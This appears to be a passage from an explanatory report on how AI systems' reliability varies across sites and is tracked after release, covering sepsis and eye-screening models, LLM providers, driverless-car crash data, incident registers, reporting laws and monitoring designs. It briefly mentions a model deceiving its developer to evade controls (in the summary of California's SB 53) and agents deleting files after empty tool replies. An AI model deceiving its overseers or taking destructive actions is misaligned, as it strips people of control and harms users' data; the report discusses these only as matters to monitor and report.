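A hospital can't rely on another's alert threshold. At these settings, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. The ranking of the sites also depends on the measure. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. If its patients had developed sepsis as often as Oregon's, and the model had distinguished those with sepsis from those without it just as well, about half of its alerts would have been right. When the researchers evaluated each score separately instead of each visit as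 a whole, Emory's AUC fell to 0.76, below Oregon's 0.79.

The model did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival or soon after, and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients are sicker and stay longer. It also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available, which removed 30% of the cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Those patients got no usable warning, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Several of these conditions occur together at the same hospitals, so four sites are too few to separate their effects.

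The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The spread between sites was about half as wide with the new version. Local fitting may explain some of the narrowing, but Epic had also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis. All four sites had fitted the model locally, so the study can't show how it performs at a hospital that doesn't.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

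Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, so a program that finds the damage in photographs could help a great deal. Google built one, which was tested on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all of them good enough to grade. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that the program caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for human graders, with slightly more false alarms.

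For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses often had to take photographs quickly and in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of them as ungradable. Its instructions were then to refer the patient to a specialist, even if the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed results. These findings are consistent with the 97%, which described only the photographs that the system accepted.

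Later results have been good. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with a specialist checking every image. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, and the specialists caught 84.8%. Google has since licensed the system to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide six million free screenings, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*.

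The best evidence from routine use comes from India. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had images regraded for 4,537 patients drawn at random from more than 600,000. The system had caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the rest. It had labelled the severe cases it missed as moderate disease, not as healthy, so the researchers counted no clinically important misses. ReachMD's *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (2025) reports that the system caught every case that needed a referral in a mobile clinic in Australia's remote Pilbara region. But that study was small. If it included 30 such cases (an invented number), the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

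Success in one Indian setting doesn't guarantee success across the country. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested another company's product, which had been developed on hospital photographs that experts took through dilated pupils with tabletop cameras. For the test, field workers went from house to house in 20 regions and used handheld cameras without dilating the pupils. The product's sensitivity was 72% among 11,199 people. A different system might have done better, but buyers should check who took the photographs before they check which country the data came from.

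### One open model on many servers

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), any company can run the model and sell access to it. Comparing these providers is cleaner than comparing hospitals because a tester can send every provider identical questions, whereas hospitals have different patients.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b through different providers, using questions from a mathematics competition (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). Six providers had a median score of 93.3%. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models, 36.7%. Azure was running old software that ignored the requested level of reasoning and always used "medium". Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

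Agents depend on tool calls, which the model has to write in an exact format. In November 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, sent 4,000 requests to each of many providers. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* shows that for one version of Kimi K2, between 72% and 100% of the tool calls were valid, depending on the provider. A provider's results with one model did not reliably predict its results with another. DeepInfra scored 100% with this version but 87% with Kimi K2 Thinking. A test of format alone would also miss valid calls made at the wrong times. All of Groq's calls were valid, but its decisions about when to call a tool matched the official service less closely than Moonshot considers acceptable.

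vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how such failures arise. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models. An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on it got 218 valid tool calls where Moonshot's own service produced almost 1,300, and found three faults:

- The prompt lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. The code that formats Kimi's prompts accepted an option to add the marker but didn't list it by name, and vLLM, as a security precaution, passes on only listed options.
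- vLLM converted blank messages into a small data structure, and the formatting code then pasted that structure into the conversation as text.
- vLLM's parser expected each call to have an identifier of the form "functions.search:2". If the model wrote "search:2", the parser threw away the whole call.

After the first two repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors came from the model calling tools that were not included in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting the words the model can choose. The weights were the same throughout, so a developer who tested only the weights would have found nothing to fix.

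Other differences come from limits and settings. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes providers that cut replies off early, allowed shorter outputs than they advertised, or rejected requests when busy. Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after retries, which reflects what a customer would experience but understates the model's ability. Providers also did noticeably worse with a newly released model than with an established one, so early evaluations are the most likely to go wrong.

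Artificial Analysis (2026) now compares providers with its own reference installation of the official weights. On hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored no more than half the reference score at the providers with the tightest output limits, because it reached the limit before it finished reasoning. On tool calling, gpt-oss-120b scored 22% at some providers and 37% on the reference installation. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, though, matched the reference within the margin of error. The differences come from engineering problems that can be corrected, so any published comparison is likely to go out of date quickly.

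Customers often blame low numerical precision, since providers can save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Low precision can ruin a model, but the number of bits alone doesn't predict whether it will. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, cites tests in which 8-bit numbers caused almost no loss, but 4-bit numbers in one part of the 8-billion-parameter model made the calculation return values that weren't numbers. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one model at three sizes. The 16-bit version scored between 8.0 points worse and 1.3 points better than the 4-bit version, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

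A benchmark can miss these changes. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), an auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison by sending each prompt many times. It found little detectable link between how far a provider's outputs departed from the reference and the provider's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. A small departure has many more chances to matter in a long agent task than in a multiple-choice exam. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recommends tests with long outputs for this reason.

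### Equal scores from different models

Models trained identically can score the same on a test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Developers then can't use the test to choose among these models, and which one they get depends on chance.

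The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the same data with the same code. They changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance details of training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary images, artificially damaged images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
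|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, about a sixth of the copies would score below 17% and another sixth above 22%. A copy's score on ordinary images gave little or no indication of how well it would handle damaged ones. On ObjectNet, the spread only doubled. In every row, the average score fell by far more than the copies differed from one another, so the conditions affected scores more than the seed did.

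The researchers found the same pattern when they trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUCs varied more on that camera than on the standard test, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) didn't easily explain the difference. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the fifth. A hospital that has validated one version of such a model can't assume that a retrained version with the same test score will work as well on its own camera.

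D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from failures that occur because a misleading cue predicts the right answer in the training data. In one case they cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Every well-trained copy would learn to use the ink and fail in a clinic where nobody had drawn any. This distinction matters when predicting accuracy by comparing models with each other.

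### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital considering a model usually has plenty of images but few expert diagnoses to check the model against. Several methods estimate the model's accuracy from the images alone.

Testers can use a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, to estimate its error rate at a new site without knowing the right answers there. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes a method that starts at a site where testers do know the right answers. Suppose the model gets 100 out of 1,000 images wrong there. Testers find the confidence level that exactly 100 images fall below, say 0.7. They then count the images below 0.7 at the new site, and if there are 180 in 1,000, they predict an error rate of 18%. The 180 images need not be the ones the model gets wrong, because only the totals have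 to match.

This method worked across a wide range of image and text tests, but it requires the same threshold to be right at both sites, which testers can't check without labels. If a model is confidently wrong about a new camera's images, the method will forecast good performance. The two eye-disease models show how this could happen, since their confidence was about equally trustworthy on four cameras but not on the fifth.

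Another method uses agreement between models. When researchers plot many models' accuracy at a new site against their accuracy at the old one, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that in such cases, the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer follows nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so testers can find the line from agreement and then use it for accuracy:

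accuracy at new site = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy at old site) + b).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), Φ converts it back, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the agreement line. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of images at the old site and 80% at the new one, while a second pair agrees on 80% at the old site and 69% at the new one. The line through these two points has a ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ −0.17. A model with 95% accuracy at the old site should have about 87% at the new one. In practice, testers would use many more pairs.

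The method fails when accuracy doesn't follow a line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) names two known exceptions. One is Camelyon-WILDS, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, and a hospital would want a forecast for this kind of change. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes an experiment that caused failure by sorting images by how blue they were, which changed the balance of common and rare features.

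Disagreement between copies of a model can warn of underspecification, because copies that learned different things give different answers when conditions change. On ObjectNet, pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Comparing copies is much less useful for detecting a mistake they all share. If every model relies on surgical ink to identify cancer, they will all classify an unmarked cancer as harmless.

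Label-free methods cannot detect when sites define the right answer differently. If two hospitals had identical patient records, but one defined sepsis by billing codes and the other by clinical signs, any label-free method would predict the same accuracy for both, although the true figures could be as far apart as Epic's and Michigan's.

### Forecasting the next site

The environment changed the AUC by as much as 0.10 across the four sepsis sites, but four sites are a weak basis for predicting the AUC at a fifth. If the four AUCs were a random sample from a normal distribution, the standard 95% prediction interval for another site would run from 0.71 to above 1.0, the highest possible AUC. More patients at the same hospitals would hardly narrow the interval, because the study already estimated each site's AUC to within about 0.01. Although the study's total sample size was 227,091, the sample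 size for this prediction is four. The sites also weren't a random sample, since all four were large health systems with researchers able to run a study.

The comparison is more useful for showing a new hospital what to look up about itself, such as how many of its sepsis patients are already ill on arrival and how quickly its laboratory returns a blood count. The hospital can then run the model silently and compare its scores with what happens to the patients. It needs about 92 sepsis cases to estimate the share the model catches to within ten percentage points. At the rates in the study, MetroHealth would see that many in 19 days and Michigan in just over a week.

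## Failure records from the field

A hospital that runs a model silently can record every patient the model scores. Most records of failures in use are less complete. Customers start on different dates, use a product at different rates and sometimes stop, and many have had no failure when engineers analyse the data. Reliability engineers developed methods to handle these problems in hardware, and they also work for AI systems if someone records how much the systems run.

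### Units that have not failed yet

Suppose a company sells an agent that keeps notes on its past tasks, and some customers' agents have stopped working. The table shows six invented customers.

| Customer | Weeks in use | Tasks per week | Total tasks | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 | Failed |
| B | 11 | 1,000 | 11,000 | Failed |
| C | 20 | 500 | 10,000 | Failed |
| D | 30 | 100 | 3,000 | Working |
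| E | 30 | 50 | 1,500 | Working |
| F | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Working |

Engineers count each customer's time from the day of installation. If they counted failures per calendar month instead, a product with a growing number of customers would seem to be getting worse.

The three agents that failed lasted 13 weeks on average. This average is a poor estimate of a typical lifetime because it leaves out two agents that have already lasted 30 weeks. Engineers call the lifetimes of D, E and F censored, meaning they know only that each is longer than the agent's time in use so far.

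To include the censored lives, engineers take each failure in turn and work out what share of the agents that had reached that age survived it. Five agents reached week 9, and four of them survived it. Three of the four that reached week 11 survived it, as did two of the three that reached week 20. The estimated share that lasts more than 20 weeks is therefore

4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 40%.

Customer F's agent doesn't enter the calculation, because it is only four weeks old. This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, assumes that the company stops observing an agent for reasons unrelated to the agent's condition. If customers cancel because their agents are getting worse, and the company counts those agents as working at the time of cancellation, the estimate will be too high.

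### What heavy users reveal

The three failures are scattered when measured in weeks, but all occurred between 9,000 and 11,000 tasks, and no working agent has done more than 4,000. This suggests that the fault depends on how many tasks an agent has done, perhaps because its notes fill up. Customer A's agent failed after nine weeks, whereas E's would take nearly four years to reach 10,000 tasks. The company can therefore expect F's agent to fail in about six weeks and D's in about 70, and can repair both before then. The 40% survival estimate applies only to this mix of customers, and a company with mostly light users would see far fewer failures by week 20.

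Six customers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Heavy users may also differ in other ways, such as giving the agent larger projects, so engineers should compare customers who do similar work. Heavy users also don't reveal faults that depend on idle time.

### Repeated failures

Most AI failures don't end the use of the system. A chatbot gives a wrong answer, and the user carries on. Engineers then count every failure instead of waiting for the first, and model the rate at which failures occur as

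λ(t) = λ₀(t) · x(t),

where x(t) is the amount of use per day and λ₀(t) is the number of failures per unit of use. If an agent fails twice in every 1,000 tasks and a customer gives it 500 tasks a day, the customer will see about one failure a day. Daily failures can rise while λ₀ falls, because a better product often attracts more use.

Ignoring exposure can reverse a ranking, as in this invented comparison of two versions of an agent:

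| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Failures | 10 | 40 |
| Failures per customer | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the heaviest users installed the new version first, it could have four times as many failures per customer as the old one but only a fifth as many per task. A company that looked only at the number of customers affected might withdraw the better version.

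### Disengagements in California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the safety driver needs to take over. The companies also report each car's monthly mileage, so researchers can calculate disengagements per mile. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Hong, Min and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that occurred at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same records by month.

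| Company | Disengagements | Thousands of miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements and Pony AI the fewest, but Waymo had the lowest rate per mile and Zoox the highest, at seven times Waymo's. The per-mile comparison isn't entirely fair either, because Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where a mile probably contains more hazards than elsewhere.

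To estimate the trends, Pan and colleagues modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

exp(α + βt) · x,

where x is the month's mileage. A negative β means that the rate per mile is falling. The usual version of this model, the Poisson, assumes that disengagements occur independently, which makes the variance of the monthly counts equal to their average. Real failures often cluster, since one bad software update or one difficult new route can cause several. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that the model predicts. With so much extra variation, a few bad months near the start can look like a trend.

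Pan and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the standard error of β by the square root of the excess, which raised Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo's estimated β was −0.021, which was about 1.9 standard errors from zero before the correction and 1.3 after it. The usual threshold is 1.96, so Waymo's apparent improvement was borderline even before the correction. Waymo may still have improved. The best estimate is still a fall of about 40% over the two years, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 30%.

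The earlier study had concluded that the disengagement rate fell at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI. It relied partly on formulas from software testing, where engineers keep removing faults, and none of those formulas can describe a rate that rises indefinitely. Hong and colleagues also fitted a more flexible curve, which worked much better than the formulas for Waymo and Pony AI, the two companies whose monthly counts varied too much for the Poisson model. The researchers found no sign that some cars were more prone to disengage than others of the same company, so the extra variation probably came from periods when disengagements were more or less frequent. Pony AI's steep improvement is also based on very little driving, since all its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that averaged about ten miles a day.

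These records are now at least seven years old, and they are weak evidence about crashes. A disengagement depends on the safety driver as well as the car. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a car that runs a red light adds nothing to the count if the driver doesn't react. If a company tells its drivers to be more cautious, its disengagement rate will rise with no change in the software. Pan and colleagues advise against pooling disengagements with crashes, which are rarer and more serious. Driverless cars also have no safety driver to take over.

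### Crash rates of driverless cars

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. It left out motorways and counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
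|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, but its advantage was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The Austin figure is almost uninformative, because two crashes in about 560,000 miles are consistent with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

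Companies running driverless cars must report far smaller crashes than most drivers would, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 of Waymo's 372 crashes as reportable, and the result depends on this judgement. All 372 crashes together come to about 7.4 per million miles, which is more than the human rate, but the human rate includes only crashes serious enough to reach the police. For Waymo's rate of reportable crashes to equal the human rate, about 203 of the 372 would have to be reportable. The researchers would have had to misjudge nearly half of the crashes they set aside as minor, which is unlikely.

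Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below its human benchmark of 3.77. It also reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. Teoh and colleagues found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81%, from much lower rates (0.28 against 1.49). Waymo counts any alleged injury, and it raises the human benchmark to allow for unreported crashes and for the busier streets its cars use. The two methods give nearly the same reduction despite their different assumptions, which is good evidence that the reduction is real.

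Part of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car had no one inside to injure.

A low crash rate also doesn't rule out other kinds of failure. The Waymo cars that stalled during San Francisco's power cut appear in these figures only if they hit something. And Waymo's total mileage is still slightly below the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

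### Crash reports without mileage

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate those competitors' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead examines how likely a crash is to be of a particular type once it has happened, which doesn't require mileage. Jang collected records of 2,450 crashes that companies had reported to the US government since 2021 and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police reports.

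Single-vehicle crashes' share of all crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer such crashes per mile. If the number of single-vehicle crashes per mile stayed the same and all other crashes doubled, the single-vehicle share would fall even though the cars had become more dangerous.

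Jang also used crashes as a substitute for mileage. The more a car drives in traffic, the more often other drivers run into the back of it, so the number of times it is hit roughly measures its exposure to traffic. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The method would make a car that brakes abruptly look safer than it is, because other drivers would hit it more often per mile. Jang found no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary when hit, but that check is only indirect.

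The federal records contain traps that more data would not remove:

- Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
- Companies tow their own cars after minor crashes if the cars can't resume driving themselves. When Jang counted any towed car as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes seemed ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes were left.
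- Empty cars explained about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that injured someone.

Jang's study used a language model to classify the written crash descriptions, and the model's mistakes show the danger of relying on these descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of these crashes that way, despite instructions to judge by the point of contact. Jang therefore used the recorded point of contact for the rear-end comparison.

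### AI incident registers

For most other AI systems, the public record consists of registers such as the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, mostly from news stories. Like most case reports, the entries leave out how much the systems were used. If entries double in a year while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, provided the same share of failures reaches the register. Pan and colleagues would use such descriptions to classify causes but not to estimate rates.

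Jang's method of comparing types of failure doesn't transfer well to registers either. Car companies must report every crash above a threshold, but journalists choose which failures to cover. Suppose a register has 50 entries about dangerous medical advice and five about billing errors. If the press covers one in ten of the medical failures and one in 10,000 of the billing errors, there were 500 medical failures and 50,000 billing errors.

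Comparing two registers can give a rough estimate of the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. If one has 100 entries, the other has 80 and 20 appear in both, the second register contains a fifth of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, the total is about 400. But registers often draw on the same news stories, which makes the overlap larger than chance would produce and the estimated total too low. Even a correct total would not give a failure rate, which also depends on how much the systems were used.

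Registers are more useful for designing stress tests, because an entry may describe a condition that no tester had thought of. If agents from several companies have deleted files after a tool returned an empty reply, other developers should test how their own agents handle empty replies, however rare the failure is.

Pan and colleagues call for a shared repository that records each agent failure together with task-hours or tool calls, software version, tools, memory and permissions, so that failure rates can be calculated. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should link data on how people use AI with data on incidents. Companies already hold much of the usage data, so the main obstacle is getting them to share it.

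### Who must report failures

Several laws now require companies to report serious failures.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
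| US crash-reporting order | 106 named vehicle companies | Crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance | 5 days for severe crashes; the 15th of the next month for others |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

**European Union.** High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. Besides the incident reports, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on these systems' performance throughout their lifetime. The data could include exposure, but the law doesn't require providers to publish them. In 2026 the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned,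 and to August 2028 for the rest (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the law will take full effect in 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so the new dates alone don't determine when providers must start monitoring and reporting. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025.

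The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, issued its crash-reporting order in 2021. It raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date may reflect the new rule rather than safer cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* confirms that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

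Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location. NHTSA had already turned down similar requests. It explained in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), that the order exists to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. This reasoning makes sense for finding defects, since a single report can justify an investigation. But David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argues in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand on a large scale.

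A company also has to know about a crash before it can report it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* reports that Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another after a month, when federal investigators called. NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer with better data from its cars may report more crashes for that reason alone.

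California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. As enacted, its narrow definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage). It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Anthropic's idle-session bug and the false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly fall outside this definition. The state keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish anonymous summaries from 2027.

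## Monitoring after release

Reporting laws apply only once a company knows something has gone wrong, and to find out, it has to monitor the system in use. Monitoring can reveal failures under conditions nobody thought to test, because real users create those conditions, but usually someone has to experience the failure first. How many people experience it depends heavily on how the company monitors.

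The support agent in the earlier example handles a million requests a day and fails on 50, all of them among the 5,000 billing questions about a discontinued plan.

### What each design can detect

In shadow deployment, a company runs a new version beside the old one. Both versions receive every request, but customers see only the old version's replies. The new agent would make its 50 mistakes on the first day without harming anyone, though somebody would still have to find them among a million replies. As in a replay, the new version's mistakes can't build up over a conversation. The company has to pay for twice the computing. It also has to block the new version's actions, since otherwise both versions could refund the same customer.

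In a staged rollout, the new version answers a small share of real traffic first. The remaining customers serve as a comparison group, which helps engineers distinguish a fault in the new version from something that affects everyone, such as a holiday rush. Each stage has to last long enough for failures to appear. At 1% of traffic, the agent would fail about once every two days, so it would have only a 2% chance of failing during a one-hour stage. A small stage also can't reveal a fault that appears only at full volume, like the queue of help requests that stopped Waymo's cars.

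Another design is to grade a random sample of live requests. If the company grades 1,000 a day, the sample will contain a true failure about once every 20 days. A grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers will raise about five false alarms a day, or 100 for each true failure. Tracking the share of flagged answers doesn't help much either, because the fault raises it only from 0.5% to 0.505%. A standard test would need about 17 million graded requests to have a 90% chance of detecting that rise, which would take 47 years at 1,000 a day.

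If the company instead grades 300 requests a day from the affected segment, it will find about three true failures and 1.5 false alarms a day. Together these make up about 1.5% of the graded requests, three times the normal share. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports the same advantage in an experiment that slightly lowered the quality of a language model's answers in one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the change, even when it sent 30% of the answers to its better grader, but one that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of grading.

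Drift detectors compare incoming requests with those from an earlier period, for example by topic, length or language. They don't need a grader, so they can check all million requests. In this example they would find nothing, because the share of questions about the discontinued plan hasn't changed. If a price rise increased that share tenfold, a detector could report the surge the same day. But it would also report a surge of questions that the agent answers perfectly.

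A company or its customers can also send fixed test prompts to the live servers at regular intervals. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the server gave for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over several requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 model services for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes.

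Most services don't report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the reply. Even with deliberate randomness switched off, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model can make it return the same one every time. If the replies used to split evenly and the model hasn't changed, ten identical replies in a row would occur by chance only once in 512 tries. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only a model's text.

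Both methods show that a model or its servers have changed, but not whether the answers have become worse. They can also miss faults that affect few requests. When 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, a test prompt sent once an hour would have reached one of those servers about once every five days.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody had defined in advance. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a program to sort 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum by theme. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about using it for mental-health support, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers also built an alarm that could have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. But they built it after the events, and a team working at the time would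 have had to pick out this theme from others that were also growing. People also tend to post about what is new or upsetting, so the number of posts doesn't measure how often failures occur.

| Design | What it would find in the example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New version run unseen | Up to 50 failures a day, with no harm | Doubles computing; can't take real actions |
| Rollout to 1% of traffic | Up to one failure every two days | Misses faults that need full volume |
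| 1,000 random requests a day | One failure in 20 days | About 100 false alarms per failure |
| 300 requests a day from the segment | Three failures a day | Someone must know the segment |
| Drift detector on inputs | Nothing | Can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones |
| Fixed test prompts | Nothing, unless they cover the segment | Cover only what someone chose |
| User reports | One every two days, if 1% of affected customers complain | Miss failures that users don't notice |

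### Searching for an unknown segment

Usually the company doesn't know which segment is failing. Suppose it divides its traffic into 200 equal segments and grades 300 requests a day from each, or 60,000 in total. At Li's prices for a strong model grader and short texts, this would cost about $94 a day. Human graders spending two minutes on each request would need 2,000 hours a day. A model grader therefore makes the search affordable, at least for short conversations, but the false alarms remain a problem.

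A healthy segment produces 1.5 flags a day on average, and the affected one produces 4.5. If the company investigates any segment with five or more flags in a day, it will catch the affected segment in about two days on average. A healthy segment reaches five flags on 1.9% of days, but the 199 healthy segments together produce nearly four false alarms a day.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of segments. If the company accepts a 5% chance per day overall, each segment is allowed 0.025%, which raises the threshold to eight flags. False alarms fall to about one a month. But the affected segment has eight or more flags on only 9% of days, so the average wait for a true alarm rises to 12 days, during which the agent fails nearly 600 customers.

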